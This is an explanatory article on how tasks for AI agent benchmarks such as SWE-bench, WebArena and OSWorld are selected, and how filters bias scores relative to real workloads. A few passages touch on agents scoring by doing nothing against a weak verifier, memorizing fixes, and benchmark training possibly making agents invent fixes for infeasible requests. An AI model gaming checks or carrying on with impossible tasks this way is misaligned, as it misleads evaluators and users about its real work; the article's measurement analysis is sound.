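# How tasks for AI agent benchmarks are chosen, and what the choice leaves out

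## Agent benchmarks and what it means for their tasks to be selected

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI system acts over several steps in an environment and is scored on the result. The system, or agent, is usually a large language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, click through web pages or query a database. Older tests of language models mostly graded a single answer to each question. In SWE-bench, the best-known agent benchmark, agents receive problem reports from open-source Python projects and try to fix the code.

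Makers of agent benchmarks usually keep only tasks that have a known solution, an automatic way to check an attempt, and a request clear enough that two readers would understand it the same way. A score on these tasks can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the work people want done. Survey statisticians have long had a simple formula for how far off such a score will be, though the quantities in it are usually unknown.

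### The parts of a task

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a small software task that shows most of a task's parts. A login page lets users in when the password field is empty. The request is a sentence or two telling the agent to fix this. The environment is a working copy of the program with the flaw, and the tools let the agent read files, edit them and run tests. The verifier, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, consists mainly of two tests. One submits an empty password, the other submits no password value, and the program must reject both.

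The verifier normally checks the state of the environment when the agent stops, rather than what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, and the verifier checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

The remaining part is the reference solution, a solution known to the benchmark's makers that shows the task can be passed. For the login flaw, it would be a few lines of code that reject an empty or missing password. A task can be defined without one. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark with tasks in several media, defines a task as six items, none of which is a reference solution: an instruction, a starting workspace, a set of tools, a list of required output files with conditions they must meet, a scorer and a time limit. An agent could attempt the login task, and the two tests could grade the attempt, even if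 nobody had ever repaired the flaw. Other designs do need reference material for grading. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), each task runs on a remote machine with a folder of correct results. The agent cannot see this folder, but the scoring program may compare its contents with the agent's output.

Benchmark makers have good reason to want a reference solution even when grading does not depend on one. Anthropic recommends one for every task, because a working answer that passes all the checks proves that the task is solvable and the checks are set up properly. It also warns that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. This advice is sound, but requiring a reference solution for admission limits the benchmark to tasks that somebody has already solved.

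*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a rigorous agent evaluation. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the agent has succeeded if the verifier reports a pass. Both conditions concern tasks already in the benchmark, so a benchmark could meet them and still contain only tasks involving the kind of login flaw that some developer found easy to fix and test.

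### Population, frame and inclusion

The vocabulary for this problem comes from household surveys. Lepkowski's *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, defines the target population as the collection of elements about which a survey is meant to produce estimates. The sampling frame is the material from which the survey draws its sample, and it often differs from the target population. For example, a survey team may use a police address register that is missing some households, or deliberately leave out a region with civil unrest. Lepkowski warns that the final report may then make unqualified statements about the whole country.

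For an agent benchmark, the target population is all the tasks to which the score is meant to generalize. For a software company, this might be every bug report and change request that arrives in a year. The sampling frame might be the list of reports that a developer closed with a code change and a test. That list leaves out reports that nobody managed to fix and those that a developer answered with "this is not a bug".

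A task's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the benchmark, which is zero for any task outside the sampling frame. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) defines a probability sample as one in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of inclusion. Evaluators can weight the results from such a sample to correct for unequal chances, but weighting cannot make up for tasks that could never enter. A selection effect is the difference in score due to the inclusion rule, calculated as the score on included tasks minus the score on the wider population.

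Random selection is uncommon. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and treated the items in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. They found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least part of the benchmark, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. A larger share, 46.2%, relied at least partly on criterion sampling, in which the makers filter a larger set by stated rules. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the shares for agent benchmarks alone may differ. The source of the items can also bias a benchmark unintentionally. In one of the review's examples, questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's results on them would not predict how well it handles larger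 numbers.

### The selection identity

Suppose the target population holds N tasks and the benchmark's rules would admit N₁ of them. Write π for the eligible share, N₁/N. Let μ₁ be an agent's mean score on the eligible tasks and μ₀ its mean score on the others. The agent's total over the whole population is N₁μ₁ + (N − N₁)μ₀, and dividing by N gives

population mean = πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀.

A benchmark that samples fairly among the eligible tasks estimates μ₁. Its error as an estimate of the population mean is therefore

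μ₁ − [πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀] = (1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Lepkowski's formula for the bias from households missing from a survey's sampling frame also applies to tasks missing from a benchmark. The error is small if few tasks are left out, or if the agent does about as well on those tasks as on the rest. Lepkowski adds that in most surveys neither the share left out nor the difference between the two groups is known.

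Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests in a year, of which 400 would qualify for a benchmark. An agent completes 320 of those 400 (80%) and 180 of the other 600 (30%). That is 500 of the 1,000 requests, so the benchmark score of 80% is 30 points higher than the agent's success rate on all requests, which is 50%. The gap equals the share of requests the benchmark leaves out (0.6) multiplied by the difference between the 80% and 30% success rates (0.5).

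Suppose the previous version of the agent scored 40% on the eligible requests and the same 30% on the others, for a population mean of 34%. Between the two versions, the benchmark score rose by 40 points, while performance on the whole workload rose by 16. The benchmark's error grew from 6 points to 30, although its tasks did not change.

A benchmark can also understate what the agent would do across the population, because μ₁ can fall below μ₀ if makers keep only tasks that are hard for current models.

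Selection is also rarely all or nothing. If task i has inclusion probability pᵢ and the agent's expected score on it is yᵢ, the error of a large benchmark is approximately the covariance of p and y across the population, divided by the average of p. The error therefore comes from a correlation between a task's chance of inclusion and the agent's expected score on it. When every eligible task has the same chance and every other task has none, the formula reduces to (1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), where π is the share of tasks that are eligible, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the agent's average expected scores on eligible and ineligible tasks.

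Even a weak correlation between which items are selected and how they are rated can bias an average. Kawano and colleagues took a set of conversations in which users had rated every response from a language model. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then computed averages as if the samples were random. When they labelled 5% of the responses, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so far less often. They quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The study used ratings of chat responses, not agent tasks, and its selection was mild because every response had some chance of being included.

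More attempts at each task also cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They give the variance of an average over M tasks as (τ² + σ²)/M, where τ² is the spread of true success probabilities across tasks and σ² is the average noise from a limited number of attempts at each. More attempts reduce σ², and more tasks reduce the whole expression, but the selection error depends on neither the number of attempts nor the number of tasks.

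### Scoring tasks that have no solution

For some of the excluded tasks, μ₀ has to be defined before anyone can measure it, but the identity treats it as already defined.

Suppose that 400 of the company's 600 excluded requests are possible to complete, though nobody has shown how or no test could check the result. The other 200 are infeasible, meaning that nobody can properly complete them as stated with the information, tools and permissions available. One might require a change that contradicts another requirement, and another might require data that the agent has no right to open. No final state of the program counts as success on these requests. If they all score zero whatever the agent does, a careful refusal scores the same as an invented fix that breaks something else, and even a flawless agent can score at most 800 out of 1,000. An evaluator could legitimately drop infeasible requests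 from the target population, but the remaining requests would represent a workplace where somebody has already sorted the possible from the impossible, which is often part of the job.

μ₀ is better defined as a measure of correct handling, which means completing a feasible task and correctly abstaining from an infeasible one. Correct abstention means stopping, declining, asking or changing nothing when that is the right response. False continuation, which means carrying on as if an infeasible task could be completed, counts as failure.

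Some tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket whose terms forbid it. Zhu and colleagues found that the verifier accepted an empty response to these tasks. On the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o at 35%, even though it could not look up a booking or read a fare rule. A usable definition of correct handling of the ticket request would require the agent to check the fare, tell the customer why the change is not possible and leave the booking alone.

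The choice of definition changes the totals substantially. Suppose the company's agent completes 160 of the 400 feasible but excluded requests and abstains correctly on 20 of the 200 infeasible ones. These are the 180 successes in the earlier example, and the population mean is 50%. A second agent with the same 80% benchmark score and the same 160 completions, but with correct abstentions on 180 of the infeasible requests, would have a population mean of 66%.

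### Two uses of a score

People use benchmark scores to compare systems on a fixed test and to predict how a system will perform on real work. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy, in the wording of NIST's summary, *New Report*, is performance on the set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries wider uncertainty, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

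When a filter has shaped a benchmark, most questions similar to those in it would also have passed the filter. Generalized accuracy is therefore μ₁, in the notation above, for a larger supply of eligible tasks. It does not include μ₀, so it still does not measure the population mean.

Task selection often distorts comparisons between agents less than it distorts their scores. If two agents would both score 50 points lower on the excluded tasks, the benchmark overstates both by the same amount and still ranks them correctly. Some evidence suggests that rankings hold up better than scores. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how rankings of image-recognition models carried over from one dataset to quite different ones, while their accuracies did not. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found something similar when using subsets of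 tasks from eight agent benchmarks to predict results on the full sets. The best subsets reproduced the ranking of agents with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96, but they predicted scores much less consistently. They explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time and predicted its score from the others' results, but 54% when he held out a random fifth of the agents together.

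These results deserve weight, but they do not settle how agents compare on tasks that the filters exclude. Every task in Ndzomga's study had already been admitted to a benchmark, so the study could not show whether rankings hold on tasks that benchmark makers rejected. Hardt adds that the old stability does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now used for language models. Rankings could also reverse once excluded tasks are counted. Suppose agent A scores 80% on eligible tasks and 30% on the rest, while agent B scores 75% and 40%. If π is 0.4, A's population mean is 50% and B's is 54%, so the benchmark ranks A first even though B would serve the company better. Such a reversal could happen if training for benchmark success made an agent more inclined to produce a fix even when a request calls for none.

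Prediction depends on the level of the score, so the full error (1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀) affects it. It also requires specifying whose work the score should predict. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If the proportions are reversed, the rate is 65%. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper, argues that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would observe in deployment. It proposes judging benchmarks by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between rankings on the tested tasks and on tasks outside the test. The paper acknowledges that parts of its case are untested. Its criterion also concerns rank, so a benchmark could score well on it and still be off by 30 percentage points on the share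 of work an agent can take over.

### Four stages of selection

A task from the target population typically goes through four stages before it appears in a published benchmark. First, it has to be in the source that the benchmark's makers search, commission or generate tasks from. Then somebody has to prove that it can be solved, usually by running a reference solution against the verifier. Human reviewers judge whether the request is clear and the checks are fair. Finally, the makers may keep or drop the task according to how often existing models solve it. The order varies, and one step can cover two stages. For example, a fix that a project has already accepted supplies both the task and the proof that it can be solved.

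A task's probability of inclusion is the product of its chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. A task with a 50% chance at each of the four stages has a 1 in 16 chance of being included. If its chance at any stage is zero, it can't be included, however careful the other stages are. Reviewers can only reject tasks that reach them, so they can't recover a good task that the source never listed.

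Losses are also easier to count at some stages than at others. Lepkowski observes that people missing from the frame are less visible to survey researchers than people who decline an interview, because researchers can at least count the refusals. Similarly, benchmark makers can count the candidate tasks that fail the reference run, the review or the difficulty filter, but they have no list of the tasks that never entered the source.

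## Tasks taken from issues and merged code

The tasks in the best-known software benchmarks come from records of finished work. Open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub keep a public list of issues (tickets that report bugs or request features) and a full history of changes to the code. Anyone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers merge or reject. A merged pull request that resolves an issue provides nearly every part of a task. The issue becomes the request, the code before the change becomes the environment, the change itself becomes the reference solution, and the tests that the developer added become the verifier.

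Tasks of this kind are solvable by construction, because each one could enter the benchmark only after somebody had solved it.

### The SWE-bench pipeline

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023. They preferred popular packages because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more tests. The benchmark draws on 12 of these projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. The selection therefore favored well-maintained, well-tested projects even before any filtering.

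The 12 repositories held 93,139 pull requests. A script kept those that maintainers had merged, that changed at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, and whose title, description or commit messages named an issue that the pull request resolved, in a phrase such as "fixes #24". These three conditions left 11,407 candidates, or 12.2%. The paper gives only the combined count, so the loss from each condition is unknown.

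Jimenez and colleagues then ran every candidate. They restored the code to its state before the change, installed it, added the pull request's tests and ran them. Next they applied the rest of the pull request and ran the same tests again. They kept a candidate only if it had at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that fails before the reference change and passes after it. They also dropped candidates whose first run produced certain naming errors. Such an error usually means the tests call a function or class that the fix introduced, under a name nobody could guess from the ticket.

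This stage left 2,294 tasks, 20.1% of the candidates and about 2.5% of the original pull requests. Installation and test runs alone removed roughly half of the candidates in a typical repository, so the fail-to-pass and naming rules must have removed more than half of what remained. The naming rule is fair to agents, but it excludes requests for new features most often, since they are the most likely to introduce new names.

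The filters also changed the mix of projects. Django supplied 18% of the pull requests and 37% of the final tasks, while Matplotlib supplied 18% of the pull requests and 8% of the tasks. More than a third of a SWE-bench score therefore measures performance on Django, a single web framework. Candidates made up 17% of Django's pull requests and 6% of Matplotlib's, and a larger share of Django's candidates remained after the test run.

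The surviving tasks are mostly small. The median reference solution changes about 15 lines in a single function, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test.

Requiring tests reduces the number of usable pull requests, as Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge. When they assembled a separate training set from 37 other repositories, they dropped the requirement that a pull request change any tests to get a much larger set of about 19,000 examples. They could do so because training on a known fix, unlike scoring an agent's attempt, does not require running it.

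The 2.5% is a share of pull requests, but a company that wants to know how an agent would handle its tickets needs the eligible share of tickets, π in the earlier notation. Many tickets never lead to a pull request, so they are missing from the 93,139, and many pull requests never had a ticket. π could be higher or lower than 2.5%, and the published counts are not enough to calculate it.

Other researchers had good reasons to copy this method. The requests come from real users, the code is large and untidy, as real code is, and a computer can grade the result. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, credits the way SWE-bench was made for its realism and lists many later benchmarks that extend it to other languages and kinds of task.

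### The same filters on 29.5 million pull requests

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a far larger part of GitHub, covering 20 programming languages. They wanted the tasks more for training agents than for scoring them, and they published the count at every stage.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage | Repositories left |
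|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | – | 145,306 |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29.1% | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9.4% | 50,797 |
| Repository has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 72.5% | 21,692 |
| Installs, runs and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7.1% | 4,006 |
| Issue text judged clear | 33,049 | 79.9% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97.1% | 3,617 |

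About one pull request in 920 became a task. This overall share is the product of the shares in the third column, as in the earlier formula for inclusion probability. The individual shares depend partly on the order of the stages. If Badertdinov and colleagues had checked for issue links first, that filter would have removed a different number of pull requests, but the final tasks would have been the same.

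Three requirements account for nearly all of the loss: tests, a link to an issue, and a working installation with a fail-to-pass test. Unlike the other two, installation depends on the benchmark makers' tools as well as the developers' habits. A language model agent explored each repository, tried to install it and wrote a script for running its tests. It had one attempt per repository, using the code from the newest candidate task, and the pipeline reused the script for all of that repository's older tasks. This worked for only about 20% of repositories.

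Some of the repositories that an agent fails to install would have worked with more attempts. Badertdinov and colleagues took 103 repositories for which people had already written working installation instructions and let an agent try each one ten times. They counted an attempt as successful only if it produced exactly the same set of fail-to-pass tests as the human-written instructions. With the best configuration, the agent succeeded on 27.1% of the repositories in a single attempt and on 62.7% at least once in ten. All 103 projects could be installed, so the remaining failures were due to the agent.

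Stopping after one attempt saved effort, but it also affected which projects ended up in the sample. Attempts commonly failed because of missing system libraries, incompatible versions of programming tools, or packages that require a password to download. Every project also had to run inside one container, a sealed copy of a small computer system. As a result, the sample has limited coverage of software that needs several services, an external database or a message queue to run realistically. Many companies run such software, and an agent's score on single-container projects may not predict how well it would handle it.

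Badertdinov and colleagues also dropped the requirement that a pull request be linked to an issue. They took more pull requests from repositories that had installed successfully and had a language model write a request for each from the developer's description and the code change, which produced more than 120,000 extra tasks. To check whether such requests revealed the solution, they generated them for 509 pull requests from another benchmark and had a model compare them with the existing task descriptions. The model flagged 23% as revealing some extra detail of the implementation and 2.4% as revealing the solution outright. Dropping the requirement adds work that nobody filed an issue for, but the language model writes each request after seeing the solution, and the researchers describe these tasks as lower-confidence.

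### Which tickets get through

A project's ticket list contains many outcomes other than a tidy fix. The table below follows some typical tickets through the SWE-bench rules.

| Ticket | What happens in the project | Result under the SWE-bench rules |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | A maintainer closes it and points to the earlier report | Out: no pull request resolves it |
| Not a bug | A maintainer explains that the program works as intended | Out: no pull request, or a documentation change with no fail-to-pass test |
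| "Won't fix" | Maintainers understand the request and decline it | Out: no merged pull request |
| Cannot reproduce | Maintainers ask for details, get none and close the ticket | Out: no pull request resolves it |
| Abandoned attempt | Somebody opens a pull request, but nobody merges it | Out: the merge filter removes it |
| Fix without a test | A merged change resolves the ticket but touches no test files | Out: the test filter removes it |
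| Fix that does not name the ticket | A merged change includes tests but no ticket number | Out: the link filter removes it |
| Fix spread over several changes | Several merged pull requests each do part of the work, and the last one closes the ticket | Partly in: the last pull request may enter as a smaller task |
| Ordinary fixed bug | One merged pull request names the ticket and adds a test | In, if the code installs and a test goes from fail to pass |

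The published funnels count pull requests, so the first four kinds of ticket usually don't appear in them. The right response to each of these tickets is a decision, an explanation or a question, and an agent would be wrong to change the code. It would also be wrong to change the code when somebody has already fixed the bug, a case that researchers have since tested deliberately.

The "not a bug" row simplifies a messy category. Researchers at Saarland University read more than 7,000 issue reports by hand and found that 33% were misclassified. These reports had led to a new feature, a documentation update or internal code cleanup rather than a bug fix. Some of them still become benchmark tasks, because a new feature may well come with tests, but a documentation update almost never makes a failing test pass.

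A fix spread over several changes creates a different problem, because a task made from one of them leaves out the rest. *ApacheJIT* (2022), a dataset for predicting bugs in Apache Software Foundation projects, is based on 56,929 fixed bug reports. Developers sometimes made several attempts before closing a report because the early ones were incomplete or wrong. *ApacheJIT* keeps only the latest change for each report and acknowledges that this loses some real fixes. Under the SWE-bench rules, a task made from the last of three pull requests starts from code that already contains the other two, so the agent does only the final step, and the earlier steps may have been harder.

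### Research on missing links between bugs and fixes

There is some evidence on how the work left out by the link filter differs from the rest. It comes from researchers who, long before language models could fix bugs, tried to predict which parts of a program would break. They learned from past bugs by matching each ticket to the code changes that mentioned it.

Bird, Bachmann and colleagues asked in *Fair and Balanced?* (2009) whether the matched bugs were a fair sample of all fixed bugs. They compared the problem to polling by telephone in 1948, when telephone owners were richer than average and voted differently. They collected tickets and code histories from five open-source projects: the programming tools Eclipse and NetBeans, the Apache web server, the office suite OpenOffice and the desktop system Gnome. They also used existing datasets for Eclipse and AspectJ, an extension of the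 Java language.

Their definition of bias is a comparison of distributions. Let B_f be all the bugs marked as fixed in the ticket database, and B_fl those linked to a code change. The linked bugs are a fair sample if

p(features | B_fl) = p(features | B_f),

where the features include a bug's severity, how long it stayed open and the experience of the person who closed it. Researchers can test this because the ticket database lists fixed bugs whether or not they are linked. They cannot run the same test on the code changes. An unlinked bug fix looks like any other change, so nobody knows the full set of fixes without reading the whole history.

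Bird and colleagues found strong evidence of bias. As *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (Nguyen, Adams and Hassan, 2010) summarizes their results, more severe bugs were less likely to have a link, and bugs fixed by experienced developers were more likely to have one. Bird and colleagues also gave BugCache, a well-regarded system for predicting bugs, deliberately skewed selections of past bugs to illustrate how such bias could harm its predictions.

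Finding the fixes that had no link required someone to read the change history. Bachmann, Bird and colleagues (2010), in *The Missing Links*, built a tool for reconstructing missing links and recruited a core developer of the Apache web server to use it. The developer examined every change from a six-week period, about 500 in total, and recorded which ones fixed bugs. The study found "serious and consequential problems" in the linked data. Because it covers six weeks of one project and relies on one expert, it is weak evidence of how large the problem is elsewhere. Measuring what the link filter leaves out of a modern benchmark would require the same method, and the study's small size suggests how much work that would take.

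Nguyen and colleagues tested whether stricter record-keeping would solve the problem by studying IBM's Jazz project, where the tools required developers to name a ticket whenever they submitted a change. Over 14 months the project fixed 13,367 issues, of which 82% had a link to code. Among real defects, linked and unlinked bugs had nearly identical distributions of severity, but the difference in experience remained. The researchers concluded that the bias comes more from the way people develop software than from careless matching. If they are right, a better script for finding links would enlarge a benchmark without making it representative. Their evidence comes from a single commercial project, and they asked others to repeat the study.

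Data with biased links can still be useful for some purposes. A blog post with preliminary results, *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (2012), reports a negligible effect on some kinds of bug prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found that mislabelled tickets barely affected prediction models. However, predicting which files contain bugs is more like ranking agents than estimating how much of a workload an agent can complete, and selection matters more for that estimate.

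These studies mostly concern projects that kept tickets and code in separate systems. GitHub keeps them together and can close a ticket automatically when a merged pull request names it, so developers have a reason to add the link. Links still go missing. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of methods for tracing bugs to their origin, notes that most software systems don't require a link between reports and changes, and that developers may forget to add one. None of this research measured whether unlinked bugs are harder for AI agents. If severe bugs are harder to fix and less often linked, selecting only linked fixes raises scores, but that is a guess until someone runs agents on unlinked fixes.

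### What later benchmarks changed

Later benchmarks removed or softened some of these filters. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, using recent issues and a much wider set of projects. They started with 8,577 Python repositories that had over 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Requirements on activity and the share of Python code reduced these to 3,316, and a licence check left 2,609. An agent did the setup that human engineers had done for earlier benchmarks, building a separate environment for each task. It could install only package versions that existed on the date of the original code, which prevented many failures caused by newer, incompatible versions.

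The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, fewer than 4% of the eligible projects. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench's collection script with a more reliable method of matching issues to pull requests. They still required a linked issue, a change to the tests and at least one fail-to-pass test. They also required test results to stay the same over repeated runs, which excludes intermittent bugs whose test results also vary.

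In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) changed the source of tasks more radically. They looked for pairs of consecutive versions of the code that together capture the resolution of a problem, rather than for pull requests that name an issue. The changes to the test files became the verifier, and the remaining changes became the reference solution. People then wrote a problem statement from whatever records existed, along with a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of functions that the tests expect. A well-tested change can therefore become a task even if nobody wrote a usable ticket for it, but the agent receives a much better specification than the original developer may have had.

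Deng and colleagues also wanted harder tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro excludes trivial edits, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. This makes the test harder, but small repairs are also part of software work, and the benchmark would understate an agent's usefulness to a company that needs many of them.

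The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, most of which contribute between 50 and 100, so no project dominates as Django does in SWE-bench. Eighteen of the repositories are private code bought from startups. GPT-5, one of OpenAI's leading models when the paper appeared, solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from the startups. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Better models have since appeared, but the gap is still informative because the two groups of tasks went through the same kind of human preparation and test-based checking. Some of the gap may come from public code that the models saw in training, and some from the difficulty of the startups' code. The scores cannot separate these causes, but they show that the choice of source can greatly affect results even when the later filters stay the same.

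Some benchmarks also select projects by licence. SWE-Bench Pro takes its public tasks only from projects with strong "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. SWE-rebench V2 accepts only permissive licences, which impose few conditions. A project's licence can therefore determine which benchmark can include it, regardless of the work itself.

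*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) describes an attempt to recover good tasks that filtering would discard. The benchmark covers 13 programming languages, including Kotlin, Scala and Swift, that earlier benchmarks largely neglected and that have few candidate tasks. One agent attempts each task, language-model judges look for faults in the description or the tests, and another agent repairs them. The reference solution stays fixed, and tasks with a faulty one are discarded.

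From a pool of 3,261 candidates, the older SWE-rebench V2 method would have supplied 68 of the final tasks, and the new method supplied 202. Much of the gain came at the stage when the tests were first run, where the number of candidates that passed rose from 6 to 86 for Kotlin and from 2 to 78 for Scala. The older method appears, from the logs, to have lost many of these because their tests would not compile against the old code. In a compiled language, one reference to a function that does not exist yet can stop a whole group of tests from running. The older filter's results therefore depended as much on how the tests were written as on whether the task was sound.

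Repair can also change what an agent is asked to do. One Longtail-SWE ticket, a request to let users merge two statistical summaries, originally had 68 words. The repaired version had 401 and described special cases that the tests checked but the user had never mentioned. The repaired task can be graded more fairly, but it is less like the original ticket.

The repairs begin only after the filtering steps that remove the most candidates. All 3,261 candidates were already merged pull requests with tests and a link to exactly one issue. Dobrovolskii and colleagues also required at least five added lines in the main code and took larger changes first when they could not process everything. Their method recovers flawed records of finished work, but it still leaves out declined requests, abandoned attempts and fixes without tests.

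### What fresh dates change

SWE-bench-Live uses recent issues to avoid training leakage. Language models learn from public text and code, which may include the fix that a benchmark asks for. A model that has seen the fix can repeat it without being able to solve similar problems. If the issue appeared after the model's training data was collected, the model cannot have memorized its fix.

The evidence on how much leakage matters is mixed. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on SWE-bench tasks from before 2023 as on later ones. When Anthropic's Claude 2 was shown the files that needed editing, it solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Scores that low left little room for a difference. Zhang and colleagues later found that the same combinations of agent and model did consistently worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, which they read as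 a possible sign of overfitting to the older benchmark. Dates are also an imperfect safeguard because, as Dobrovolskii and colleagues point out, companies often do not disclose when their training data ends, and a model's release date does not settle it.

Even a perfect safeguard against memorization would leave the error that comes from selection. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of a company's requests would qualify for a benchmark and that an agent scores 80% on the benchmark. Suppose also that 10 of those 80 points come from memorized fixes, so the agent would really complete 70% of the company's eligible requests and 30% of the others. Its success rate on all requests is then 46%, and the benchmark overstates this by 34 points. Switching to issues too recent to have been memorized lowers the score to 70% and the error to 24 points. The remaining 24 points come from selection.

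Using only recent issues can make a benchmark more likely to leave out bugs that take developers a long time to fix. An issue from January 2024 could enter the first release of SWE-bench-Live even if its fix took more than a year to merge, while an issue from early April 2025 had to be fixed within weeks. The tasks in that release are spread fairly evenly over the months, which suggests that this limit only modestly reduced the number of newer tasks. The effect would grow if evaluators used only the latest month's issues so that the tasks were newer than each new model, because a bug that took half a year to fix could never qualify.

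## Tasks written by people or generated by programs

Most work people do on computers leaves a less complete record than a merged pull request. People comparing two flights or cleaning up a spreadsheet don't file a ticket first, and no test suite checks the result. To cover such work, benchmark makers write tasks themselves, ask other people for them or generate them with software. This lets them design the request, the starting state and the verifier together, without waiting for a developer to fix something, though in nearly every case a solution still exists before the task does.

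### Requests written for copied websites and desktops

WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose which kinds of site to copy by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and noting what they had been trying to do. They then built an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for developing software and a system for managing an online store, and filled them with data from real sites. The copies avoid the robot checks and changing content that would make it hard to compare agents fairly on live websites.

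The researchers used the histories to choose the kinds of site, but made up the requests themselves after exploring the copied sites for a few minutes. Each request had to take more than one or two actions, be creative, and work as a template with replaceable parts. For example, a writer can replace the site names in "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" to make further tasks. The researchers made 812 tasks from 241 templates.

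The creativity rule makes the most common requests less likely to enter the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues considered plain account creation too obvious and asked writers to add conditions that made a request more unusual. If agents do better on common requests, this rule lowers the benchmark score (μ₁) below the score they would get in everyday use (μ₀). Requiring tasks to be checked automatically may raise the score, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

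Templates also reduce the information in a score, because an agent's results on similar tasks tend to agree. Survey statisticians often approximate the equivalent number of independent tasks as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the number of tasks, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 3.4 tasks per template and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, WebArena's 812 tasks would give about as much information as 370 independent ones. The actual ρ is clearly below 1, since OpenAI's GPT-4 often solved one version of a request and failed another. For instance, copying one named code repository is much easier than copying all of a company's repositories.

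Apart from a few deliberately impossible requests, every WebArena task has a solution because an annotator had to complete it. Two people found the answer to each factual question, and a third settled disagreements. For tasks that change a site, three of the researchers wrote programs to check the result.

In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. They looked for tasks in tutorials, how-to sites, video clips and question forums, and used views and votes to judge which examples were popular and helpful. A task based on a tutorial usually has a published solution. They found too few examples online of work that spans several programs, so they brainstormed more. They also included 30 infeasible requests, mostly for features that users had imagined or that no longer existed.

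Xie and colleagues focused on open-source programs, such as the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, partly because these make it easier to set up a task and read the result. A typical verifier still took about two hours to write and check. The benchmark therefore includes little of the work people do in commercial accounting software, however common that work is.

The nine people who prepared OSWorld's tasks were all computer science students. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark with 300 tasks on several platforms, employed 30 computer science graduate students for about 2,800 hours. Each wrote tasks for software they had used, and they revised tasks so that those on different platforms would take a person a similar number of steps. This makes scores easier to compare across platforms, but the difficulty of the tasks no longer reflects what people do on each platform.

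### Questions written from the answer

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general AI assistants. One question is how many patients a US government website lists as enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. The person who wrote the question found the answer, 90, in eight steps, which took eight minutes.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) required question writers to base each question on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia or an attached file. The answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time and not appear online in plain text. A person also had to be able to find the answer in a reasonable time. The paper compares these questions to "proof of work", a type of computing puzzle that takes effort to solve but is easy to check.

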